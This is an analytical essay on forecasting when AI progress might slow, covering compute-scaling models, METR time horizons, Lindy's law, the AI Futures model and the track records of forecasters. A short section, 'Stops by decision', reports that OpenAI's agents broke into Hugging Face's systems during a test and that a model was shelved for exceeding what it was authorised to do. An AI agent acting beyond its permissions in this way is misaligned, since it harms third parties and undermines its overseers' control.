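The constant $\beta$ describes how much harder new ideas become to find, and $\lambda$ how much extra experiments help. If $E$ grows steadily, the growth rate of $A$ soon settles at $\lambda/\beta$ times the growth rate of $E$. If training and experiments also grow at the same rate, $g$, the horizon's growth rate is

$$\gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)g$$

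where $\gamma$ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Everything in front of $g$ is constant, so if the growth rate of compute halves, the horizon takes twice as long to double.

The result depends on $\gamma$ staying the same at every scale. Whitfill and colleagues inferred this from the steady growth rates of horizons and compute up to 2025. They also checked it on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each trained by the same method at several sizes. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in horizons within each group of results, and 95% after they corrected for how developers had divided compute between parameters and training text. But they estimated most of the horizons from benchmark scores, and the largest models fell a little below the line.

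They then applied the formula to OpenAI's own spending forecasts, under which its compute grows at about the usual rate until 2028 and more slowly after that. A one-month horizon at 50% success arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens after compute growth slows. If $\gamma$ shrinks with scale, and there were hints of this in the largest models, the delays get longer, with a one-week horizon coming seven years late instead of two.

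People disagree about the second assumption, that experiments are what limits algorithmic progress. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to the model, halving compute growth still cut horizon growth by about 45%. But the model rules out AI systems speeding up research without more hardware. Kwa and colleagues thought AI would probably automate much of this research once horizons reached tens of hours. They also expected limits on compute to slow horizon growth only "somewhat", because developers would put more effort into algorithms.

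Some made-up numbers show how much depends on this disagreement. Let compute grow fivefold a year and the efficiency of algorithms threefold, so that effective compute grows fifteenfold, and let horizons double every four months. If effective compute then grows by a different factor $G$ each year, the doubling time in months is

$$4 \times \frac{\ln 15}{\ln G}$$

The last column shows how long an agent with a 16-hour horizon would take to reach one working month.

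| Growth in compute per year | Growth in algorithms per year | Doubling time | From 16 hours to one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 3 times | 4 months | 14 months |
| 2 times | 3 times | 6 months | 20 months |
| 2 times | 1.6 times | 9 months | 31 months |
| none | 3 times | 10 months | 33 months |

In the third row, algorithmic progress slows in proportion to growth in compute, as it does in the 2025 model. Six months would be a setback and nine months a fairly serious one, but progress doesn't stop in either case. Every row assumes constant returns: each tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies the horizon by the same amount at any scale, whether the increase comes from chips or ideas.

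The second and last rows are probably too hopeful, because some algorithms help more at larger scales. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a hypothetical design that improves efficiency by 10% in small runs and fourfold in large ones. If researchers discover it and then train much bigger models, part of the improvement they measure comes from the added compute. Without that compute, the same discovery would be worth less, so "algorithmic progress" would slow even if researchers' ideas were as good as before.

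The size of the effect depends on how companies measure efficiency. In Davidson's example, one year's algorithms look about three times as efficient as the previous year's when compared at the new year's larger scale, but they are 2.5 times as efficient at the old scale. He guesses that companies compare their models every few months, and compute grows little in that time, so the distortion would be small. He asks companies to publish the data needed to check this.

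A bigger problem with the 2025 model is that it relies on horizons having grown at a constant rate, but since 2024 they have been doubling roughly every four months instead of every seven. Compute shows no matching acceleration. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which is slower than in 2023. The leading laboratories may have increased their own compute faster than that, but METR was also confident that compute had not caused the recent acceleration at Anthropic. So the ratio between horizon growth and compute growth has probably changed, and it could change again. The model is still good evidence that slower compute growth would mean slower progress, but its dates deserve much less weight.

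### The predictions by December 2026

Enough time has passed to check some of these forecasts.

| Prediction | Year | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers exhaust high-quality text before 2027 | 2022 | researchers revised the date to about 2028 |
| Text could run out within months | 2024 | frontier models kept improving |
| Scaling has "a couple of orders of magnitude" left, or none | 2024 | compute still growing, but developers train differently |
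| Fourfold growth in training compute remains feasible until 2030 | 2024 | too early to judge, with chips in short supply |
| Reasoning training slows to the general rate by about 2026 | 2025 | no slowdown visible in capabilities |

The forecasts of a data shortage did worst as predictions of when progress would slow, though they may have been right that good new text was getting scarce. In late 2024, news reports claimed that ever larger training runs on text were bringing smaller gains than developers had hoped for, as one would expect from a shortage. But OpenAI had already released o1-preview by then, and Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes o1's improvement to a new training method rather than a large increase in training compute. Someone who correctly predicted trouble with text would still have been wrong to expect a plateau in 2025.

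The studies of hardware have done better so far. In 2024 Epoch named memory and packaging as the parts of chip production most likely to hold back growth, and noted that manufacturers had sold nearly all their high-bandwidth memory until 2026. Demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, according to a November 2026 overview listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Power has not yet stopped the largest sites from growing. The record for computing capacity in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The current holder, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, had about 0.95 GW of capacity in September 2026 by Epoch's estimate, close to the low end of the range given for 2030.

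Growth has so far continued at 2.5-fold a year despite a shortage of chips. The mix of hardware is also changing. By Epoch AI's measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, because running agents depends more on memory and the links between chips. A limit expressed in FLOP would not capture this improvement.

The same figures suggest a slowdown that no capability trend shows. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If their compute grows fourfold a year while the world's grows 2.5-fold, their share rises by 60% a year and would go from a quarter to the whole in about three years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's. In the 2025 model, going from fourfold to 2.5-fold growth lengthens a four-month doubling time to six months. This estimate is rough, and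 the slowdown would start earlier and more gradually because other users would object long before the three companies had every chip. Tracking the companies' share of the world's AI compute could show this limit approaching.

### The case that the limits are close

Some well-informed people think that scaling is already reaching its limits. Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) asks a panel of experts for a report every five years, and the third appeared in November 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, summarises the report's argument that scale drove the main advances of the past five years, but that developers are now short of new high-quality data and compute for the largest models costs too much. The panel included Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who has argued that the returns to size alone are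 shrinking.

The panel's argument about money is well supported. Anthropic spent nearly \$10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of close to \$40 billion a year, up from \$433 million in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that this spending is growing fourfold a year, and OpenAI's threefold. Three more years of fourfold growth would take Anthropic to about \$2.6 trillion a year, more than 4% of what the world pays its workers. In 2024 Epoch AI argued that investing trillions would make sense if AI could replace human labour on a large scale. But the panel finds no effect of AI yet in economy-wide statistics or in companies' returns, and concludes that AI "is not yet paying its way". If that doesn't change, investors could end the growth in spending before any physical limit does.

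Cost had already pushed companies towards smaller models. AI as Normal Technology noted in 2024 that OpenAI charged a quarter as much for GPT-4o as for GPT-4, although GPT-4o was at least as good. It took this as a sign that customers cared more about price than capability. A company that agrees has little reason to pay for the next tenfold increase in computing power, even if it can get the chips.

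Two of the field's pioneers also expect scale to matter less. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, saying that nobody will reach human-level AI "just by scaling LLMs" (large language models). Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, says the age of scaling gave way around 2025 to an age of research, "just with big computers". The same article finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon, and describes the skeptics' view as largely a hunch.

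Much of this case applies to only one way of making progress. The AI100 panel expects the next phase to come from better algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. If so, the capability trend may well continue even though the source of progress changes, as happened around 2024. The panel could therefore be right about scaling even if a forecaster who extended METR's line is also right about time horizons.

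### Stops by decision

In 2026 OpenAI briefly stopped some of its training for a reason none of these estimates included. Its agents had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test in July. On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused part of its reinforcement learning, the training that rewards models for completing tasks, for two weeks. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it also kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

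After further incidents, it paused training its most capable models again in September, the Associated Press reported. The Wall Street Journal then reported, according to Reuters, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

OpenAI stopped because of how its models behaved, not because it had run out of chips, power or text. A better estimate of any resource would not have helped anyone foresee this. Capability curves would not have helped either, because a model's horizon doesn't show whether its developer will feel able to release it.

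The interruption was short. By 17 November Epoch AI had tested a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to its list of publications. If horizons double every four months, a two-month delay leaves the frontier about 30% below its trend, a gap that would fall within METR's measurement error. A one-year pause would leave it at an eighth of the trend, which would be clear on a chart, but only afterwards.

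Pausing training delays an ability, whereas shelving a release can hide one that already exists, because charts of capability mostly plot the models that outsiders can test. A flat stretch on these charts could therefore mean that companies had become more cautious about releasing models while their best systems kept improving.

AI as Normal Technology came closest to predicting this. It argued that the end of scaling would be "ultimately a business decision" and therefore hard to predict. But it was describing commercial decisions, like the one that ended the race for faster processors, whereas OpenAI stopped for safety reasons while customers were waiting.

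Voters can make such decisions too. Constantin reports that in November 2026, US voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Epoch AI had mentioned political obstacles in 2024, mostly to power plants, transmission lines and gas pipelines, and thought government support might overcome them. It did not quantify these obstacles, which would have been hard because there is no measurable stock of public consent.

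### Errors in both directions

An input study estimates when growth must slow by taking the earliest limit on its list. Finding a substitute for a scarce input can only push the slowdown back. Better filtering, repeated use of the same text and reasoning training made the forecasts about text too pessimistic in this way. A cause missing from the list can only bring the slowdown forward, as when OpenAI's pauses interrupted training while every listed resource was still available. Forecasters have no reason to think that these errors cancel out.

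The list of possible limits identifies quantities that people can track, such as chip packaging capacity, new power connections, and the laboratories' share of the world's chips. If growth slowed, researchers could check these first. The list is less useful for estimating how likely a slowdown is, because that also depends on future inventions and on decisions nobody has had to make yet.

Even foreseeable substitutes are hard to add to such a list, because they often require more of another input. Epoch AI speculatively estimated that replacing natural text with AI-generated text would double the compute needed for a training run. That would ease the data shortage but use up the power supply sooner, and Epoch already expected power to be the first limit.

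## How forecasters allow for a stop they cannot see

Every trend forecast allows in some way for inventions and decisions that its list of inputs leaves out, sometimes only by assuming that the trend will not stop.

### Lindy's law

The simplest way to allow for an unseen stop uses only the trend's age. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argued in May 2026 that the best way to predict the end of a trend is to understand the process behind it. He argued that anyone who doesn't understand it should fall back on Lindy's law, under which a process will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. His example is a visitor to a geyser. If the geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago, an eruption in the next hour is very unlikely, because the visitor would have to arrive at the very end of an enormous cycle. If it last erupted ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour is quite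 likely.

Suppose a trend is $a$ years old, will last $T$ years in total, and we are looking at it at a random moment of its life. The share of its life that has passed, $a/T$, is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend lasts at least $s$ more years if that share is no more than $a/(a+s)$, so

$$P(\text{at least } s \text{ more years}) = \frac{a}{a+s}$$

Alexander dates the present era of AI scaling from 2019, which makes it seven years old. It has a 7/9 (78%) chance of lasting another two years and a 22% chance of ending sooner.

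He also writes that we might expect the trend to continue for another seven years "on average", but seven years is the median. The average is infinite, because the probability of the trend lasting longer falls so slowly as the years increase. The formula gives a 50% chance of at least seven more years, a 25% chance of at least 21, and a 1% chance of at least 693.

The answer depends heavily on when one starts counting. Reasoning models are about two years old. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year for a decade, according to *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026). The table includes a period of 14 months because a 16-hour time horizon would take that long to reach one working month if it doubled every four months.

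| Trend counted from | Age | Chance it ends within 14 months | Chance it ends within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reasoning models | 2 years | 37% | 50% |
| 2019, Alexander's choice | 7 years | 14% | 22% |
| Start of the decade of steady growth in compute | 10 years | 10% | 17% |

The first row is a reasonable choice because Alexander's rule covers the time until a trend "changes shape", counted from the last change, and METR's trend seems to have steepened in 2024. But a change of shape can also be an acceleration, as the 2024 change seems to have been, so neither the 50% nor the 22% is strictly the chance of a slowdown.

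More basically, nobody has shown that the lifetimes of technological trends follow this distribution. Alexander assumes it and admits that he doesn't know what it means for AI. The distribution implies that a trend becomes less likely to end as it ages, since the risk of ending in the coming year is about one in $a$. That is plausible for a trend that has survived many different shocks, but a trend that is using up a fixed stock of something should become more likely to end, as the growth in clock speeds did while engineers lowered the threshold voltage.

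The assumption that we are observing the trend at a random moment is also doubtful, because people examine a trend once it has become impressive, which may be late in its life. Still, the calculation is a useful check on overconfidence. Someone who is sure that the trend will end this year, or that it won't end this decade, needs evidence beyond the trend's age.

### Weighting the shapes

Forecasters can also fit several curves and give each a weight. Moss fitted four shapes to METR's results, and the four shapes matched the data about equally well, so the data could hardly change the weights a forecaster started with.

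For example, suppose a forecaster starts by giving the saturating shape 20%. If all the shapes explain the data equally well, it still has 20% afterwards. If the others explain the data twice as well, its share falls to

$$\frac{0.2 \times 1}{0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 2} \approx 11\%$$

Forecasters have to get the initial 20% from elsewhere, such as the history of other technologies or a view about inputs. They also have to divide it among possible ceilings. If they assign half of it to ceilings above one working month, only the other half lowers the chance of reaching that milestone.

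Forecasters sometimes make this choice by setting a single number. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) examines an AI Futures Project forecasting model that has 33 parameters. One of them sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the one before, and changing it could move the predicted automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has eight parameters, so it is easier to see which assumptions matter, but a simple model can still leave out the cause of a stop.

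### Models built from drivers

The AI Futures Project's 33-parameter *AI Futures Model* (2025) is the most developed attempt to forecast the drivers of the trend instead of the trend alone. It starts with METR's exponential and a guess at the time horizon of an Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a leading company's entire coding staff. The trend then bends down if growth in compute, labour or data slows, and up if AI systems help with research or longer tasks get progressively easier to master. The forecasters run many simulations with different parameter values to get a range of dates. Whitfill and colleagues use similar reasoning in their model of compute slowdowns but leave out AI's help with research.

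This lets forecasters base a predicted slowdown on a cause. If they expect investment or chip production to grow more slowly after a certain year, the model shows progress slowing from about then. However, only some of the parameters are based on data, and the others are guesses.

A permanent stop short of automated coding is much harder to represent. In the version the AI Futures Project published in August 2026, the share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-curve with a ceiling above 100%. The forecasters thought a ceiling of exactly 100% was unrealistic because it would leave a few tasks at which people were always better. They may be right, but the only S-curve in this part of the model therefore cannot level off before AI can do all the coding. A similar argument supports the upward bend in time horizons. If AI systems will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length,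 the horizon must eventually become infinite. Someone who doubts that premise can choose a slower curve, but running the simulations will not test whether the premise is true.

The August update also added two ways to estimate when automated coding will arrive, using AI companies' revenue and "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. The time left is then

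$$5 \times \log_2\left(\frac{20-1}{2-1}\right) \approx 21 \text{ months}$$

The same formula has no term for a stop. If current uplift were 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, it would give 44 months.

All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be somewhat more confident. The forecasters say they tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters, but acknowledge that they may have been biased towards their existing views. The agreement is some evidence about the speed of progress but only weak evidence against a stop, because each method extends a trend and an unexpected obstacle could affect all three.

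### Allowances added by hand

Since the model can't include causes that nobody has thought of, the forecasters adjust its output.

| Forecaster | Output of the model | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Eli Lifland, December 2025 | median of late 2030 | mid-2032 |
| Lifland, December 2025 | 90th percentile of 2062 | 2085 |
| Brendan Halstead, August 2026 | 70% chance by January 2030 | 60% |
| Halstead, August 2026 | nearly 90% chance by January 2035 | 80% |

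The adjustment in the last row has the largest effect on the chance of a long delay. It raises the probability that automated coding will not have arrived by 2035 from a little over 10% to 20%, so about half of that 20% comes from Halstead's judgement that the model's figures felt too confident.

Lifland was more specific, saying that data might be a tighter bottleneck than the model assumes and that the model might contain mistakes. He also pointed out that he had moved an earlier model's date for a superhuman coder from December 2028 to 2030, and that by December 2025 he thought 2030 looked more accurate. But by November 2026 he expected AI to automate all of AI research, not just coding, in 2027. If he is right, the earlier model's date was already too late, and his adjustment made the error larger. Allowing for unknown obstacles may still be reasonable, but this shows how little evidence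 there is for how large the allowance should be, or even whether it should move the date later or earlier.

The forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown such as government intervention. The project made this explicit only in August. Its earlier documents implied that the forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, but some forecasters were assuming there would be none. Readers who want the actual probability of a milestone therefore have to adjust for the chance of a deliberate delay, which is hard to ignore after OpenAI's pauses in 2026. If the model gives a 70% chance of reaching the milestone by some date, and there is a 30% chance of a pause long enough to push it past that date, the adjusted probability is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%.

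### When self-improvement would run down

Models of AI-driven research can, however, specify some conditions for a slowdown. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines a common equation for the efficiency $A$ of AI systems that do all of their own research:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

Here $k$ is a constant, $\lambda$ describes how much extra research effort helps, and $\beta$ describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, growth accelerates until, in the equation, $A$ becomes infinite at a finite date. If $\lambda$ is smaller, growth is slower than exponential. Few people, if any, think $A$ would really become infinite. Ord treats the infinity as a sign that something outside the equation must take over before that date.

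He argues that this something is probably the time needed to get from one generation of AI to the next. Suppose the first generation takes a year to build its successor and each later one takes half as long as the one before. An unlimited number of generations would then fit into two years. But if no generation can take less than a month, for example because of the time needed to train a model, the speed-up ends after four generations and 22.5 months. From then on a new generation arrives every month, and if each brings the same proportional gain, growth is exponential again.

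Critics say a curve cannot reveal this kind of condition. It comes from the structure of the process, and people can measure how long each generation takes. It would end the acceleration, but progress would continue.

People disagree about how strong the self-improvement loop is. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that it would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He adds that he could be wrong, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Genewein and colleagues write that it is unknown at what point frictions will start to slow self-improvement, and they recommend tracking how far AI has automated research.

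### Panels and scenarios

Instead of building a model, forecasters can survey experts, who can account for things that no model contains, including politics. But the median date from a survey combines many different reasons for delay. A panel that gives 2050 might expect slow but steady progress, a long plateau, or an international treaty, and each calls for a different response.

Experts' answers also depend on how the question is worded. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median date for human-level AI was 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition. This 69-year gap suggests that the experts had no settled view of when progress would stop.

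The argument for panels is that their past forecasts can be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews 38 questions from its 2022 tournament, in which specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) estimated the risks of the coming decades. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. Language models scored much higher than expected on three well-known benchmarks, including one of competition mathematics. The superforecasters had proved their skill mostly on other subjects, where predictions against dramatic change are usually right.

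An older review published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the number of relevant publications and the growth of computing power, an input to that progress. Even a forecaster who had predicted the growth of computing power perfectly could therefore have underestimated progress in AI.

Forecasters can also use scenarios to avoid committing to a single curve. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, or ten-billionfold over a decade. They then consider what happens if investment stops growing. Better hardware and algorithms would still cut the cost of running a given AI workload about fourfold a year, or a millionfold over ten years. Comparing the two scenarios shows how much the forecast depends on investment, without requiring an estimate of how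 likely investment is to stall.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes the future in much more detail, with one ending in which AI developers slow down and another in which they race on. It gives no probability for this deliberate slowdown. Kokotajlo and colleagues called 2027 their most likely single year when they published, but their medians were somewhat later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggests reading it as an "80th percentile fast scenario". This matters for judging its record, because such a forecast should turn out too fast about four times in five.

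### Reasoning from the difficulty of the task

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that forecasts more than a few years ahead should not start from AI's current abilities. He accepts that extrapolation often works well for tasks AI can already do to some extent, but it works badly for tasks AI cannot do at all, because there is no trend to extend.

His examples are failures of that kind. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far the field had come in 20 years and concluded that human-level AI was a century or more away. In 2013 Frey and Osborne assumed that computers could take over a task only if a programmer could write out the procedure. A 2016 list of AI's important capabilities left out programming, mathematics and answering questions. In each case people expected later systems to resemble the current ones, and a new method proved them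 wrong.

Erdil proposes to reason from the human brain, which shows what is possible. The brain performs roughly $10^{15}$ operations a second, which comes to $10^{24}$ over the billion seconds or so until a person is 30. The largest training runs had passed that total about two years before he wrote. Developers can also match a person's lifetime supply of data on most tasks, but they lack an equally good learning algorithm.

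Evolution found one, and Erdil estimates that its search used far less than $10^{45}$ operations. He puts the total compute people have used so far at between $10^{26}$ and $10^{30}$, and expects it to grow a thousandfold by 2030. He then assumes that the amount needed is equally likely to fall within any power of ten between the current total and $10^{45}$. Starting from $10^{30}$, the chance of success by 2030 is

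$$\frac{33-30}{45-30} = 20\%$$

It is 16% starting from $10^{26}$. He halves the 20% to 10% to allow for errors in the model, then says the true figure should be significantly higher because AI developers have options that evolution lacked.

In this argument the brain rules out one kind of ceiling. No law of nature can prevent a machine with these resources from matching a person at a cognitive task, because people already do it. But present methods could still stall well below that level, and the argument puts no date on that. Its number also depends on the range. If the search needed at most $10^{36}$ operations instead of $10^{45}$, the same calculation from $10^{30}$ would give 50%. Treating every power of ten as equally likely is a way of expressing ignorance, and Lindy's law does much the same with time. (If every power of ten is equally likely for a trend's total lifetime, and we observe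 it at a random moment, Alexander's formula follows.)

Reasoning from first principles has a record too. The AI Futures Project lists earlier forecasts based on the brain's computing power:

| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Predicted date of human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hans Moravec | 1988 | 2010 |
| Moravec | 1999 | 2040 |
| Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg | around 2000 | late 2020s |
| Ajeya Cotra | 2020 | 2050 (median) |

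Moravec's first date was wrong, and his second was thirty years later. The other forecasts can't be graded yet. The AI Futures Project still finds the record surprisingly good compared with what most people were saying at the time, which seems fair for forecasts made a quarter of a century ahead. Tom Davidson's later model added AI's own contribution to research and predicted 2040. When the AI Futures Project updated the model with more recent data on compute and algorithms, both of which had grown faster than expected, the median moved to the late 2020s or early 2030s. A forecaster could therefore be right about the computing needed to match the brain and still get the date badly wrong.

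The failed extrapolations Erdil cites also differ from METR's trend line, which is based on measurements. Most were judgements about what kinds of task computers could do, and even Hanson's relied on experts' impressions of progress. They are a good reason to doubt that AI's present weaknesses will last, but they are weak evidence against using a measured trend to forecast the next few doublings.

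### How the forecasts have done

In January 2026 Cotra, who had made the 2050 forecast, predicted the length of task the best AI could do by the end of the year. The older trend pointed to a 50% time horizon of a little under 20 hours. Because progress might have sped up, she chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* explains why this looked too conservative within weeks. In February METR measured Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. Of the 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, the model had solved 14 at least once, though it was reliable on only four. Cotra then guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

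METR could not measure it well. Its two figures for GPT-5.6 Sol in June, 11 hours and more than 270 hours, lie on opposite sides of Cotra's original range. The forecast was probably too low, but the test's range was too limited to measure by how much.

Ryan Greenblatt first overestimated AI progress and then underestimated it. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he recalled seeing a reasonable case for 8-hour horizons by August 2025, but GPT-5's was between two and three hours. He therefore cut his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and forecast a doubling time of 170 days. Over the next six months the measured horizon rose about fourfold, doubling about every three months. The later measurement has a wide uncertainty interval, but he seems to have lengthened his timeline just before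 progress sped up.

The pace of events in *AI 2027* at first looked too fast. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving at about 70 to 90% of that pace. The scenario's largest error was in how much the public would care about AI. It also described China merging its AI projects, which had not happened.

Three months later, METR published its report on the acceleration at Anthropic and guessed that AI caused about 80% of it. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if METR was right, AI's contribution to the speed of research was now five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher, which could replace all of a company's human researchers, to arrive in 2027 barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance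 of it arriving before 2029.

That is a large change to base on one report. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the old speed. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and that the company defended its redactions by saying the evidence could have helped competitors. It quotes a sceptic who complained that the report "is missing too much". Zvi's response to the forecasts, *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. It also notes that forecasters had expected trends to slow, if anything, and that Kokotajlo had given about a 4% chance to the acceleration that followed.

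The same group had moved its forecast the other way a year earlier. In December 2025, its improved model put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. The group said that improvements to the model had changed its views more than new evidence had. The dates moved by several years in each direction within 20 months, while frontier models kept improving.

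### Wrong about speed, wrong about stopping

These are all errors about speed. Cotra and Greenblatt didn't predict a plateau, and nobody has refuted *AI 2027* by showing that progress stopped. A forecaster can learn from such errors whether to expect a doubling time of three months or six, but can learn much less about the chance that the doubling will end.

Some forecasts of a stop have failed, such as a fitted curve that put an inflection point in June 2025 and warnings that text would run out by 2024. But someone who thinks a trend will never plateau can't be proved wrong until it does, so while the trend continues, only premature forecasts of its end can fail. Processor engineers who expected clock speeds to keep rising had an excellent record in 2001 for the same reason, though clock speeds later levelled off.

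Small probabilities of a stop are especially hard to test. Suppose one forecaster gives the trend a 22% chance of ending in any two-year period and another gives it 5%. Two years without a stop would favour the second forecaster by only 0.95 to 0.78, or about 1.2 to 1. Reaching odds of 10 to 1 would take around twelve such periods, or 24 years, without a stop. The record can therefore discredit a forecaster who keeps predicting an imminent end, but it can't show whether 5% or 22% is the better estimate.

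### Signs to watch for

Forecasters can at least say in advance what would change their minds. They list signs of acceleration more often than signs of slowdown. For example, *q1 2026 timelines update* (2026) says that a METR trend clearly steeper than an exponential would shorten its forecast. It also considers revenue and studies of coding uplift. The same measurements can reveal a slowdown, some much sooner than others.

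Suppose the doubling time of METR's horizon rose from four months to eight. After $m$ months, the horizon would be below its old trend by a factor of

$$2^{m/4 - m/8} = 2^{m/8}$$

GPT-5's interval reached 2.24 times the central estimate, and with errors of that size the slowdown would stand out after about nine months. The interval for Opus 4.6 reached 5.5 times the estimate. With errors that large, the slowdown would take about 20 months to stand out, assuming the old trend is known exactly and the tasks are long enough.

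Cotra gives another reason why the horizon may become harder to interpret. People can divide a month-long software project into smaller pieces much more easily than a one-hour task. An AI that is reliable on tasks of about 80 hours might therefore manage far longer projects by dividing them up, and its measured horizon could rise sharply without a similar gain in skill. A METR colleague of hers has suggested instead measuring how long a large team would need.

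A slowdown would show up sooner in revenue. The AI Futures Project expects the leading company's revenue to grow five- to sevenfold a year. If annual growth fell from sixfold to threefold, revenue would be 29% below the forecast after six months. But price cuts could cause the same shortfall, as could shifting chips from serving customers to research.

Coding uplift is closer to what forecasters want to know, but estimates of its current level range from 1.04 to 4. A change is likely to show only if the same survey is repeated. If uplift minus one began doubling every ten months instead of every five, after ten months it would be half its expected value. Halstead suggests that such a slowdown could happen if AI systems' technical skill improves faster than their honesty and judgement, which could then become the bottleneck.

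A newer sign is the perplexity of models in pretraining, their initial training to predict text. Perplexity is loss expressed as a number of equally likely tokens to choose among. According to Zvi, in *AI #196*, OpenAI shared in November 2026 how its models' pretraining perplexity had improved over time, proposed it as a way to measure the pace of development, and asked other companies to share the same data.

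| Sign of a slowdown | How soon someone could read it | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity falls more slowly | with each large training run, first by the developer | a shift of effort towards reasoning training |
| Revenue growth drops | about six months | price cuts, or chips moved to research |
| METR's horizon doubles more slowly | 9 to 20 months | tasks that are too easy, or withheld models |
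| Coding uplift grows more slowly | about ten months, with the same survey | a change in who answers |
| The time between AI generations stops shrinking | after several generations | cautious release policies |
| No Superhuman AI Researcher | end of 2027 | a deliberate slowdown |

The last sign has a fixed date but is weaker than it looks. A forecaster who gives the researcher a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 also allows a 40% chance that it won't, and the forecast applies only if there is no deliberate slowdown.

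Several signs together would be more informative. If perplexity, revenue and horizons all slowed while spending on compute kept growing, diminishing returns would be a likely explanation. Outsiders cannot always check for this pattern, because developers decide whether to publish their perplexity figures and staff surveys, and could stop publishing them just as progress slowed.
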